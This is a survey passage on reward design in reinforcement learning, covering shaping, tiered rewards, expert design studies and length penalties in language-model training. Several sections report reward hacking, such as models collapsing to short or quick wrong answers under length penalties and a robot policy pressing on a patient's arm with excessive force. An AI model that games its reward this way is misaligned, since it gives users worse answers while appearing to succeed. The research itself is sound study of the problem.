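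Zhai and colleagues also trained Q-learning on a small version of Pac-Man, with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The learner wins by eating all the pellets before a ghost catches it, and each pellet is a subgoal. These are the shares of games that it won:

| Extra rewards | After 1,000 training games | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
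| 10 per pellet | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The pellet rewards made learning much faster but had little effect on the final result. The survival reward worked very badly, because the learner concentrated on dodging the ghost and the ghost eventually caught it anyway. The learner can collect the survival reward repeatedly, unlike the pellet rewards.

A large bonus for a subgoal that the learner can revisit may have the same effect. In another of their examples, with γ = 0.9, a subgoal gives a reward of 100 each time and the goal gives only 10. Staying at the subgoal yields a discounted return of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the planner never learns to go to the goal.

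Potential-based shaping can reward subgoals without either problem. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was negative at the start, rose with each flag and was zero at the goal. The shaping rewards therefore added up to the same positive amount, −Φ(s₀), on every route to the goal, so the learner gained nothing from detours or loops.

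### Rewards in tiers

In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) define which policies are acceptable and design a reward that produces one of them, rather than preserving the best policy for an existing reward. In their simplest case, each state is an obstacle, a goal or background, and reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode. One policy *dominates* another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on at least one of these at some point. A policy is acceptable if no other policy dominates it.

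They prove that the best policy is always acceptable if

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever. With a step penalty of c, it equals −c/(1 − γ). An ending with exactly this reward is neutral, one with a higher reward is worth reaching sooner, and one with a lower reward is worth putting off. The proof follows because a policy that reached goals earlier and obstacles later would have a higher return.

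Ranking the three rewards in the right order is not enough. In the textbook grid with slippery moves, rewards of −1 for the bad exit, −0.9 for ordinary squares and 0 for the goal satisfy this ordering. But with γ = 0.9, an agent that wanders forever gets a return of −9, so even the bad exit is worth reaching soon. Zhou, Raman and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets of correctly ordered rewards for this grid, and 90.5% of them led to a policy that another policy dominated.

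The guarantee is fairly weak, however. If one policy is 5 percentage points more likely to reach the goal but also 8 points more likely to hit an obstacle, neither dominates, so the method doesn't determine which is better, though the designer may well prefer one.

With more tiers, a designer can also reward subgoals. The rewards are never positive, and each tier's penalty must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the next tier's. With γ = 0.9 and six tiers, the rewards can be 0, −1, −11, −111, −1,111 and −11,111, from the goal down to the lowest tier. Under the best policy, the agent then moves up the tiers as quickly as it can without falling back. This route is not always the fastest way to the goal, for example if the nearest subgoal lies in the wrong direction.

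On the grid with four flags, Q-learning needed less training to reach the goal quickly with tiered rewards than with a step penalty. When Zhou, Raman and colleagues instead used the tiers as potentials to shape the step penalty, learning was orders of magnitude slower than with the step penalty alone. All the potentials below the top tier were negative, so wandering within a tier earned a positive shaping reward. In a tier with a potential of −100, for example, each step would earn 10 from shaping and lose only 1 to the step penalty. Starting every Q-table entry at 100,000 removed most of this handicap, though learning was still fastest with tiered rewards. The slow result therefore doesn't count against shaping in general, as the researchers also say. Adding a constant to the potentials might have helped in the same way.

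A neural network learning from images in three small navigation tasks also learned faster with tiered rewards than with either alternative. But the penalties grow so quickly that a program may have trouble representing them. When the researchers scaled all the rewards to between −1 and 0, the higher tiers became almost indistinguishable. In a task with four rooms, five tiers worked best, and adding more slowed learning.

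### Nine training signals on planning problems

*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of designs on nine types of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks and pushing crates. Each problem has a list of subgoals, and every move has a fixed result. The aim was to satisfy as many subgoals as possible at the same time and, among runs that satisfied equally many, to prefer the shortest.

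They argue that this aim fits poorly with rewards that add up over a run, because the quality of a run depends only on the best state it reaches. Discounting can undervalue a run that reaches its best state late. A step penalty can outweigh the reward for a subgoal. If reaching a subgoal earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.1, the learner should give up any subgoal that needs more than ten extra steps.

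A very small penalty avoids this problem if runs have a maximum length. With a limit of 1,000 steps and no discounting, a penalty below 0.001 per step can't add up to more than the reward for a subgoal. But saving one step is then worth less than a thousandth of that reward, which may have little effect on learning.

Shuhailo and colleagues trained PPO with each signal, using the same network and settings throughout. An attempt ended when the program solved the problem, reached a dead end or used up 30 seconds. After ten passes through the problems, the program had solved these shares of them, averaged over the nine types:

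| Training signal | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Final number of subgoals, plus shaping based on an estimate of the remaining cost | 41.6% |
| Final number of subgoals, paid at the end | 40.4% |
| Change in the number of subgoals at each step | 39.5% |
| Final number of subgoals, with a step penalty | 39.1% |
| Change at each step, with a penalty that shrinks over time | 38.9% |
| Change at each step, with a constant step penalty | 38.6% |
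| Increases beyond the highest number so far | 32.6% |
| Change at each step, divided by the current number | 28.1% |
| No reward; direct training on pairs of better and worse runs | 23.5% |

Rewarding changes in the number of subgoals is a form of potential-based shaping, with that number as the potential. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final number minus the starting number, so this reward ranks runs from the same start exactly as rewarding the final number does. The two signals performed about equally well.

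When the agent is rewarded only for new highs, its total reward is the best number reached minus the starting number. This matches the main aim exactly, but agents trained this way solved far fewer problems, which shows that a reward can describe the task well and still be hard to learn from.

The shrinking penalty was meant to serve both parts of the aim. At step t, counting from zero, it subtracts δ/(t + 1) − δ/(t + 2) from the reward, where δ is smaller than the value of one subgoal. The total penalty for T steps is δ − δ/(T + 1), which is always less than δ and so can't outweigh a subgoal. But the incentive to save time soon becomes negligible. With δ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 at the first step and about 0.00005 at the hundredth. Another reason for its mixed results, according to Shuhailo and colleagues, is that many steps in these problems bring no consistent improvement.

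Potential-based shaping solved the most problems overall, but its lead over the plain final reward was only 1.2 percentage points. It did better on stacking blocks (70.2% against 62.9%) and on planning routes for rovers (60.7% against 56.4%). Without those two problem types, it would have been slightly behind. It also often produced much longer plans on the rover problems. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because without discounting, the final reward gives equal returns to short and long plans with the same outcome, and shaping preserves such ties.

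Each result comes from only three training runs, and the program was tested on the same problems it trained on, so the figures don't show how well it would do on new ones. Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward had a limited effect in this setting. That is fair for the top six signals, which were within three percentage points of each other, but the other three did clearly worse. The researchers suspect that training on pairs of runs came last because it had too few runs to learn from. With that signal, the program solved 81.5% of one type of problem, more than with any other signal, but only 11.8% of another type, compared with 72.7% under potential-based shaping.

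## Reward misspecification in practice

In the planning experiments, a reward for new highs matched the main aim of the task but was hard to learn from. A misspecified reward can instead be easy to learn from, but the policy that earns the highest return is not what the designer wanted. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high return in a way the designer did not intend.

Comparing the return of the learned policy with that of the intended behaviour, both calculated under the reward as written, helps to tell misspecification from slow learning. If the learned policy has the higher return, the reward is misspecified, and further training will probably make things worse. If it has the lower return, the learner has failed to find a better policy. The reward could still be misspecified in that case, because a third policy might have a higher return than both.

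By this test, if a learner jumps into the pit in the corridor, the fault lies in the reward when c = 6 and in the learner when c = 1.

### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward within the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Most judged a reward by watching what the trained program did, and only two had scored example runs. Seven had changed the reward because the program had found a loophole, and 13 because its performance had levelled off too low.

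Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, who each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a small task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent has 200 steps on a grid with some internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. After drinking, it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 10% per step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

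The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise matches the aim exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Still, 97% of the experts added their own guidance.

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by using a planner to find its best policy, with the γ the expert had chosen. They then checked whether this policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the simple reward did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when food and water were as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%) therefore failed to encode the task, and a better learning algorithm could not have fixed them.

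### Scoring states one at a time

One of the rewards that passed only the easier test was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects close to 0.5 per step without ever eating, even though the rewards look sensible as a ranking of situations. It could instead walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and walk back. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is between three and nine steps from the water. By a rough calculation without discounting, these round trips earn about 0.62 per step when the food is three steps away, but only 0.39 when it is nine steps away, where the agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty only 39% of the time. The best policy at nine steps is therefore to stay at the water.

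Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts did the same, setting each reward by how good the situation was in itself. The algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a moderately good situation that the agent can stay in may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of the experts mentioned this. One of them, who wrote the reward above, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water.

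A similar problem appeared in the corridor with a pit once the corridor was long enough. In both cases, a designer who checks only the easy layout would miss it.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward that encodes the task can still be a poor one to learn from. Designers who choose a reward by trial and error may also end up with one that works only with the algorithm they used in the trials, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting* the reward. To find out how much the choice of algorithm matters, they trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, ten times each. They scored each reward by the total number of steps the agent spent without hunger throughout training, which favours rewards from which the agent learns quickly.

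They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

| Change | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

Changing γ can change which policy is best, so the first three rows may partly reflect misspecification. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, but the correlation for the learning rate is just as low. Some of the disagreement could be noise, since each score is an average of only ten runs.

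Booth and colleagues repeated the extreme cases 1,000 times, so noise does not explain them. In one case, the reward was 0.1 on steps when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 on all other steps. The agent was not hungry for between 5,000 and 20,000 steps of training with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 with γ = 0.8. Optimistic initial values are a likely explanation. If the table of action values starts near zero, the values of fruitless actions have to fall towards −100 with γ = 0.99 but only towards −5 with γ = 0.8, so the agent takes far longer to rule them out at the higher γ.

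Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards that the experts had tried and that encoded the task in easy layouts. The highest correlation between two algorithms was 0.25, for PPO and A2C, which are both policy-gradient methods. Four of the other five pairs had correlations slightly below zero.

The paper reports that the experts also often overfitted their rewards. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 (68%) were counted as overfitting, which is half of all 30 experts. An expert counted as overfitting if any reward they had rejected did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose, because a reward could fail it and still have been the best one for the algorithm the expert was using.

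But some of the choices were plainly bad. One expert rejected a reward that gave a deep Q-network about 138,000 steps without hunger and submitted one that gave it about 1,000. The rejected reward had values between −0.1 and 1, while the submitted reward had values up to 100, which may have disrupted the network the way very large bonuses do.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Even a designer who adds up rewards correctly cannot express every task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. All the rewards in the corridor are Markov rewards.

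Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Its task is to press red in one room and blue in the other, and it doesn't matter which room gets which color. If pressing red in the first room and blue in the second is an optimal policy, then red must be an optimal action in the first room and blue in the second. If the reverse policy is also optimal, then both buttons are optimal in both rooms. Pressing red in both rooms is therefore optimal too, although it fails the task.

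The task *always move in the same direction* is impossible for the same reason, and so is going all the way round a grid either clockwise or anticlockwise. Abel and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going. Including that direction in the state removes the difficulty.

A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can also avoid the problem by rewarding only clockwise travel. This approach does not work for every task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only best policy, because if a random mixture of actions is best, always playing any one of those actions is equally good.

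Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for small, fully known tasks. The designer lists the acceptable policies, and the algorithm either finds a reward that makes exactly those policies best or reports that there is none. The algorithm would not have helped most of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study, who had a correct reward available and replaced it with a wrong one.

### Length penalties in language models

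Developers now train language models with similar reward terms. The model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is a step, and the episode ends when the model finishes its answer. A reward for a correct answer acts as a goal bonus, and a length penalty acts as a step penalty. Penalties for bad formatting, overlong answers or failed tool calls resemble penalties for invalid actions.

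*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports what happened to a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a reward of

1 for a correct answer − 0.005 × number of tokens.

The accuracy and length below are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column applies the formula to them:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
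| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

Accuracy fell by a third, but the average reward rose throughout training. The penalty for 200 tokens equalled the reward for a correct answer, so using 49 fewer tokens more than made up for losing 18 percentage points of accuracy. Training increased the reward as it was meant to, but the reward was misspecified if the designer wanted to keep the accuracy.

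The same formula gives an even stronger incentive to give up on difficult problems. On GSM-Hard, a harder set, the original model was right 15.3% of the time and used 97 tokens per answer, for an average reward of −0.33. A wrong answer of one or two tokens would score higher, at almost zero, so termination bias favors a quick wrong answer here, just as it favored the pit.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a much milder penalty. The reward was

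c − 0.3 · ℓ/L,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning, and L is the limit of 8,192. The penalty can never exceed 0.3, so a correct answer always scores more than a wrong one. The model still collapsed to short answers. These are its results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, again with the approximate reward from the formula:

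| Training steps | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |

This time the collapsed model scored lower than it had at step 400 and lower than it had before training. On these problems, the learning method caused the failure.

The reward was also at fault on harder problems. A wrong answer with no reasoning scores about 0. Reasoning that uses half the length limit lowers the reward by 0.15, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 15 percentage points. On the very hard AIME 2025 problems, accuracy fell from 30% at step 400 to zero at step 1,200, yet under the formula the average reward rose from about −0.13 to −0.07. These reward figures are rough because many of the answers were longer than the limit used in training.

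### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

Both experiments used GRPO, a common method that rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the difference in reward and length for little. But if the answers are all right or all wrong, the difference comes entirely from length.

If a group has two wrong answers with rewards of −0.010 and −0.012, their weights after rescaling are +1 and −1, as if one had been right and the other wrong. A penalty a hundred times larger or smaller would give the same weights. For a model that is right 89% of the time, groups with only right answers are probably common, and each pushes the model towards shorter answers at full strength. This could explain why training kept shortening the answers after the average reward began to fall.

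In the corridor, by contrast, the size of the step penalty determines whether the best policy changes, and any c below the threshold leaves it unchanged. Two other differences limit the comparison with small grids.

A step penalty helps Q-learning explore, but it does not help GRPO in the same way because GRPO has no table of values. When all the answers in a group are wrong, a length penalty reinforces the shortest one, which discourages the model from searching for longer.

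An agent in a corridor can take the shortest path without becoming less likely to reach the goal, but a language model uses its tokens to work out the answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained several models with different methods of controlling length and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming. Some shortening may therefore maintain or even improve accuracy, but too much will reduce it.

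*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that adding the same number to the reward of every answer in a group has no effect, because only the differences between the rewards matter. A constant added for each token would still have an effect, like any other step penalty.

### Which answers to penalise

Lee and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on length penalties for wrong answers. They tested this with a bonus for short correct answers and a separate term, weighted by β, for the length of wrong ones. All three runs with β above zero collapsed, even at β = 0.01. Of the two runs with β = 0, one was still at 84.4% after 1,200 steps, and its answers were 59% shorter than before training. The other fell to 59.6%.

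Three collapses out of three against one out of two is weak evidence on its own. As printed, the formula's β term also subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which is the reverse of what their explanation assumes, though this may be a misprint. In a group of 16, no weight can exceed about 3.9 even when the lengths are nearly equal, so rescaling cannot make the weights grow without limit, as they argue it can. Steady pressure is therefore a more plausible cause of the collapses than sudden explosions in the weights.

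Their wider comparison favours the explanation. All eight methods with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six methods that had no such term or used a simple threshold.

ACOER gives a bonus for brevity only when the answer is correct, and measures length against a recent average instead of a fixed limit. It raises the weight of the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy drops by two percentage points or more. On MATH-500, it reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens per answer, a reduction of 62%. Most of the accuracy loss was in the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. A reward for correctness alone had already shortened answers by 26% without loss of accuracy.

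The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes earlier methods with similar precautions. Some apply the penalty only to correct answers, and some weaken it or switch it off when accuracy falls.

*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the problem to the optimiser instead. It uses the simplest length penalty, cutting answers off at a limit, and changes the training method. Among other changes, it rescales rewards across a batch of questions, so a group of answers whose rewards differ only slightly no longer counts as much as a group with both right and wrong answers. It cut answer length by more than 70% and was more accurate than earlier methods. Its explanation fits the MATH-500 figures above, where the model had a better policy at step 400 and further training moved it away from that policy.

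### Overlong answers and tool calls

A penalty for invalid behaviour can also encourage a model to give up and guess. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the length limit, then adjusts the reward of correct answers for length. Without that adjustment, a model with a 60% chance of finishing correctly in time, and that would otherwise exceed the limit, would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it continued. It would do better to guess if the guess had more than a 20% chance of being right. If exceeding the limit scored 0, like a wrong answer, the guess would need more than a 60% chance.

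The penalty may be reasonable if overlong answers are really that bad. But a designer who sees more guessing after introducing it should first suspect that the reward is the cause, and only then the training method.

Many developers also reward correct formatting. Lee and colleagues added 1 to the reward for an answer with the required markers, the same amount as for a correct solution. This bonus cancels out when every answer in a group has the right format. But early in training, a well-formatted wrong answer can earn as much as a badly formatted correct one. Lee and colleagues kept the bonus the same throughout, so their experiments do not show how much it matters.

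Models that call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, may stop using them. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) compared seven reward designs for a model that answers questions by querying a database of linked facts. Under one design, performance peaked and then collapsed in four training runs. The number of calls per question fell from 3.0 to 1.0 within 50 training steps. The paper notes that a failed Python program returns a readable error message naming the faulty line, while this database returned almost nothing the model could learn from.

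This looks like the suppression of legal actions in Craftax, which happened without any penalty for illegal ones. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same weight, so when a long answer is wrong, the useful tool calls in it become less likely along with the mistakes. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) also traces collapse in tool use to how training assigns credit, and proposes a method that accounts for the transitions between steps.

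The opposite problem is a model that calls tools too often. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes several earlier methods that rewarded only the final answer and capped the number of calls. A later method, OTC, rewards both answering correctly and using fewer calls. This brings back the problem with step penalties, since the model may skip a call it needs.

### Checking the reward before training

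In a small task, the most direct way to check a reward is to compute the best policy for it and look at that policy. This would have exposed all 16 faulty rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study, if the designer had tried the distant corners as well as the adjacent ones. Watching a trained program is less reliable, because a program that has not found the best policy may look fine even when the reward is faulty.

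When the best policy is too hard to compute, a designer can compare a few complete runs by hand. Knox, in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, calls this the most powerful method he knows of. He and his colleagues applied it to published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could test this way gave the crash the higher return. A simplified example shows how the reward for progress can outweigh the crash penalty. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing ends with 3, while the parked car has 0.

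One of the two rewards that passed has the same three terms as the corridor reward. It gives 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. A crash is much worse than waiting, as it should be. But even without the step penalty, trying to cross has a higher expected reward than waiting forever whenever the risk of a collision is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The step penalty raises that limit. Designers therefore need to check how a reward ranks risky choices as well as certain outcomes.

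Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such comparisons into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some runs, or gambles between runs, and the reward ranks the same ones by expected return. The score is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. This is Kendall's correlation again, so 1 means full agreement.

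In their example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. That order is right, so the score for these three outcomes would be 1. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. With the gamble included, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order, and the score drops to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

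Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the scores. But the scores were based on a ranking of runs that came from the task's own measure of success. A real designer would have to rank the runs, which takes time, and might make mistakes.

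A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a ranking made by a person. It asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Programs trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designer had seen the score and 20% when the designer had not. The groups had only six and five people, and results varied widely within each, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average.

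Knox, Booth and their colleagues also recommend separating the reward that defines the task from the reward that guides learning. A designer should be able to say in words what the total task reward means, such as the time taken or the chance of winning. The guidance may change with the algorithm. Most of the published driving rewards that Knox and his colleagues reviewed included guidance, but none of the papers they could examine in detail separated it from the task reward.

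### Treating the written reward as evidence

A program can also allow for mistakes in the reward. In *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the program treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and tries to infer the true reward from it.

In Hungry Thirsty, for example, one reward worked only when food was nearby. The program would infer from this reward that the designer was happy with the resulting behaviour in layouts with nearby food, but it would learn much less about layouts with distant food. It could then consider other rewards that lead to the same behaviour when food is nearby, including the correct one.

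Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since 25 of the rewards worked in the easy layout and only 14 in the hard one. This difference supports the assumption that written rewards are reliable mainly in the situations their designers had in mind, but it does not show whether a program can recover the right reward.

### Programs that design rewards

A program can also generate the reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a thesis, develops methods that start from a known best policy and construct an easily interpreted reward that leads the learner to that policy quickly. These methods avoid misspecification as long as the policy is right, but they require an expert who has already solved the task. Another method in the thesis lets the learner construct its own extra rewards as it trains.

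In more recent systems, a language model writes several rewards as code. The system trains a policy on each, evaluates the results and asks the model for improved versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such systems on simulated robots. In one round of a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to none. The researchers also tested 30 design variations, and only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback and keeping the best version of a policy from any point in training. By combining a few simple choices, they built two systems that ranked above all the earlier ones.

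However, robots with high scores did not always behave well. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated how well and how naturally each completed its task. Their completion ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark's scores on simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly on humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. Two hand-written programs scored about as well on the same walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

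In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's main reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did badly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences, which the system had not been optimising.

The ratings of naturalness are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The force on the arm does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is hard to see on video, so a system that relies on a model to judge videos could miss it too. The researchers recommend giving such models measurements like force and speed as well as pictures.
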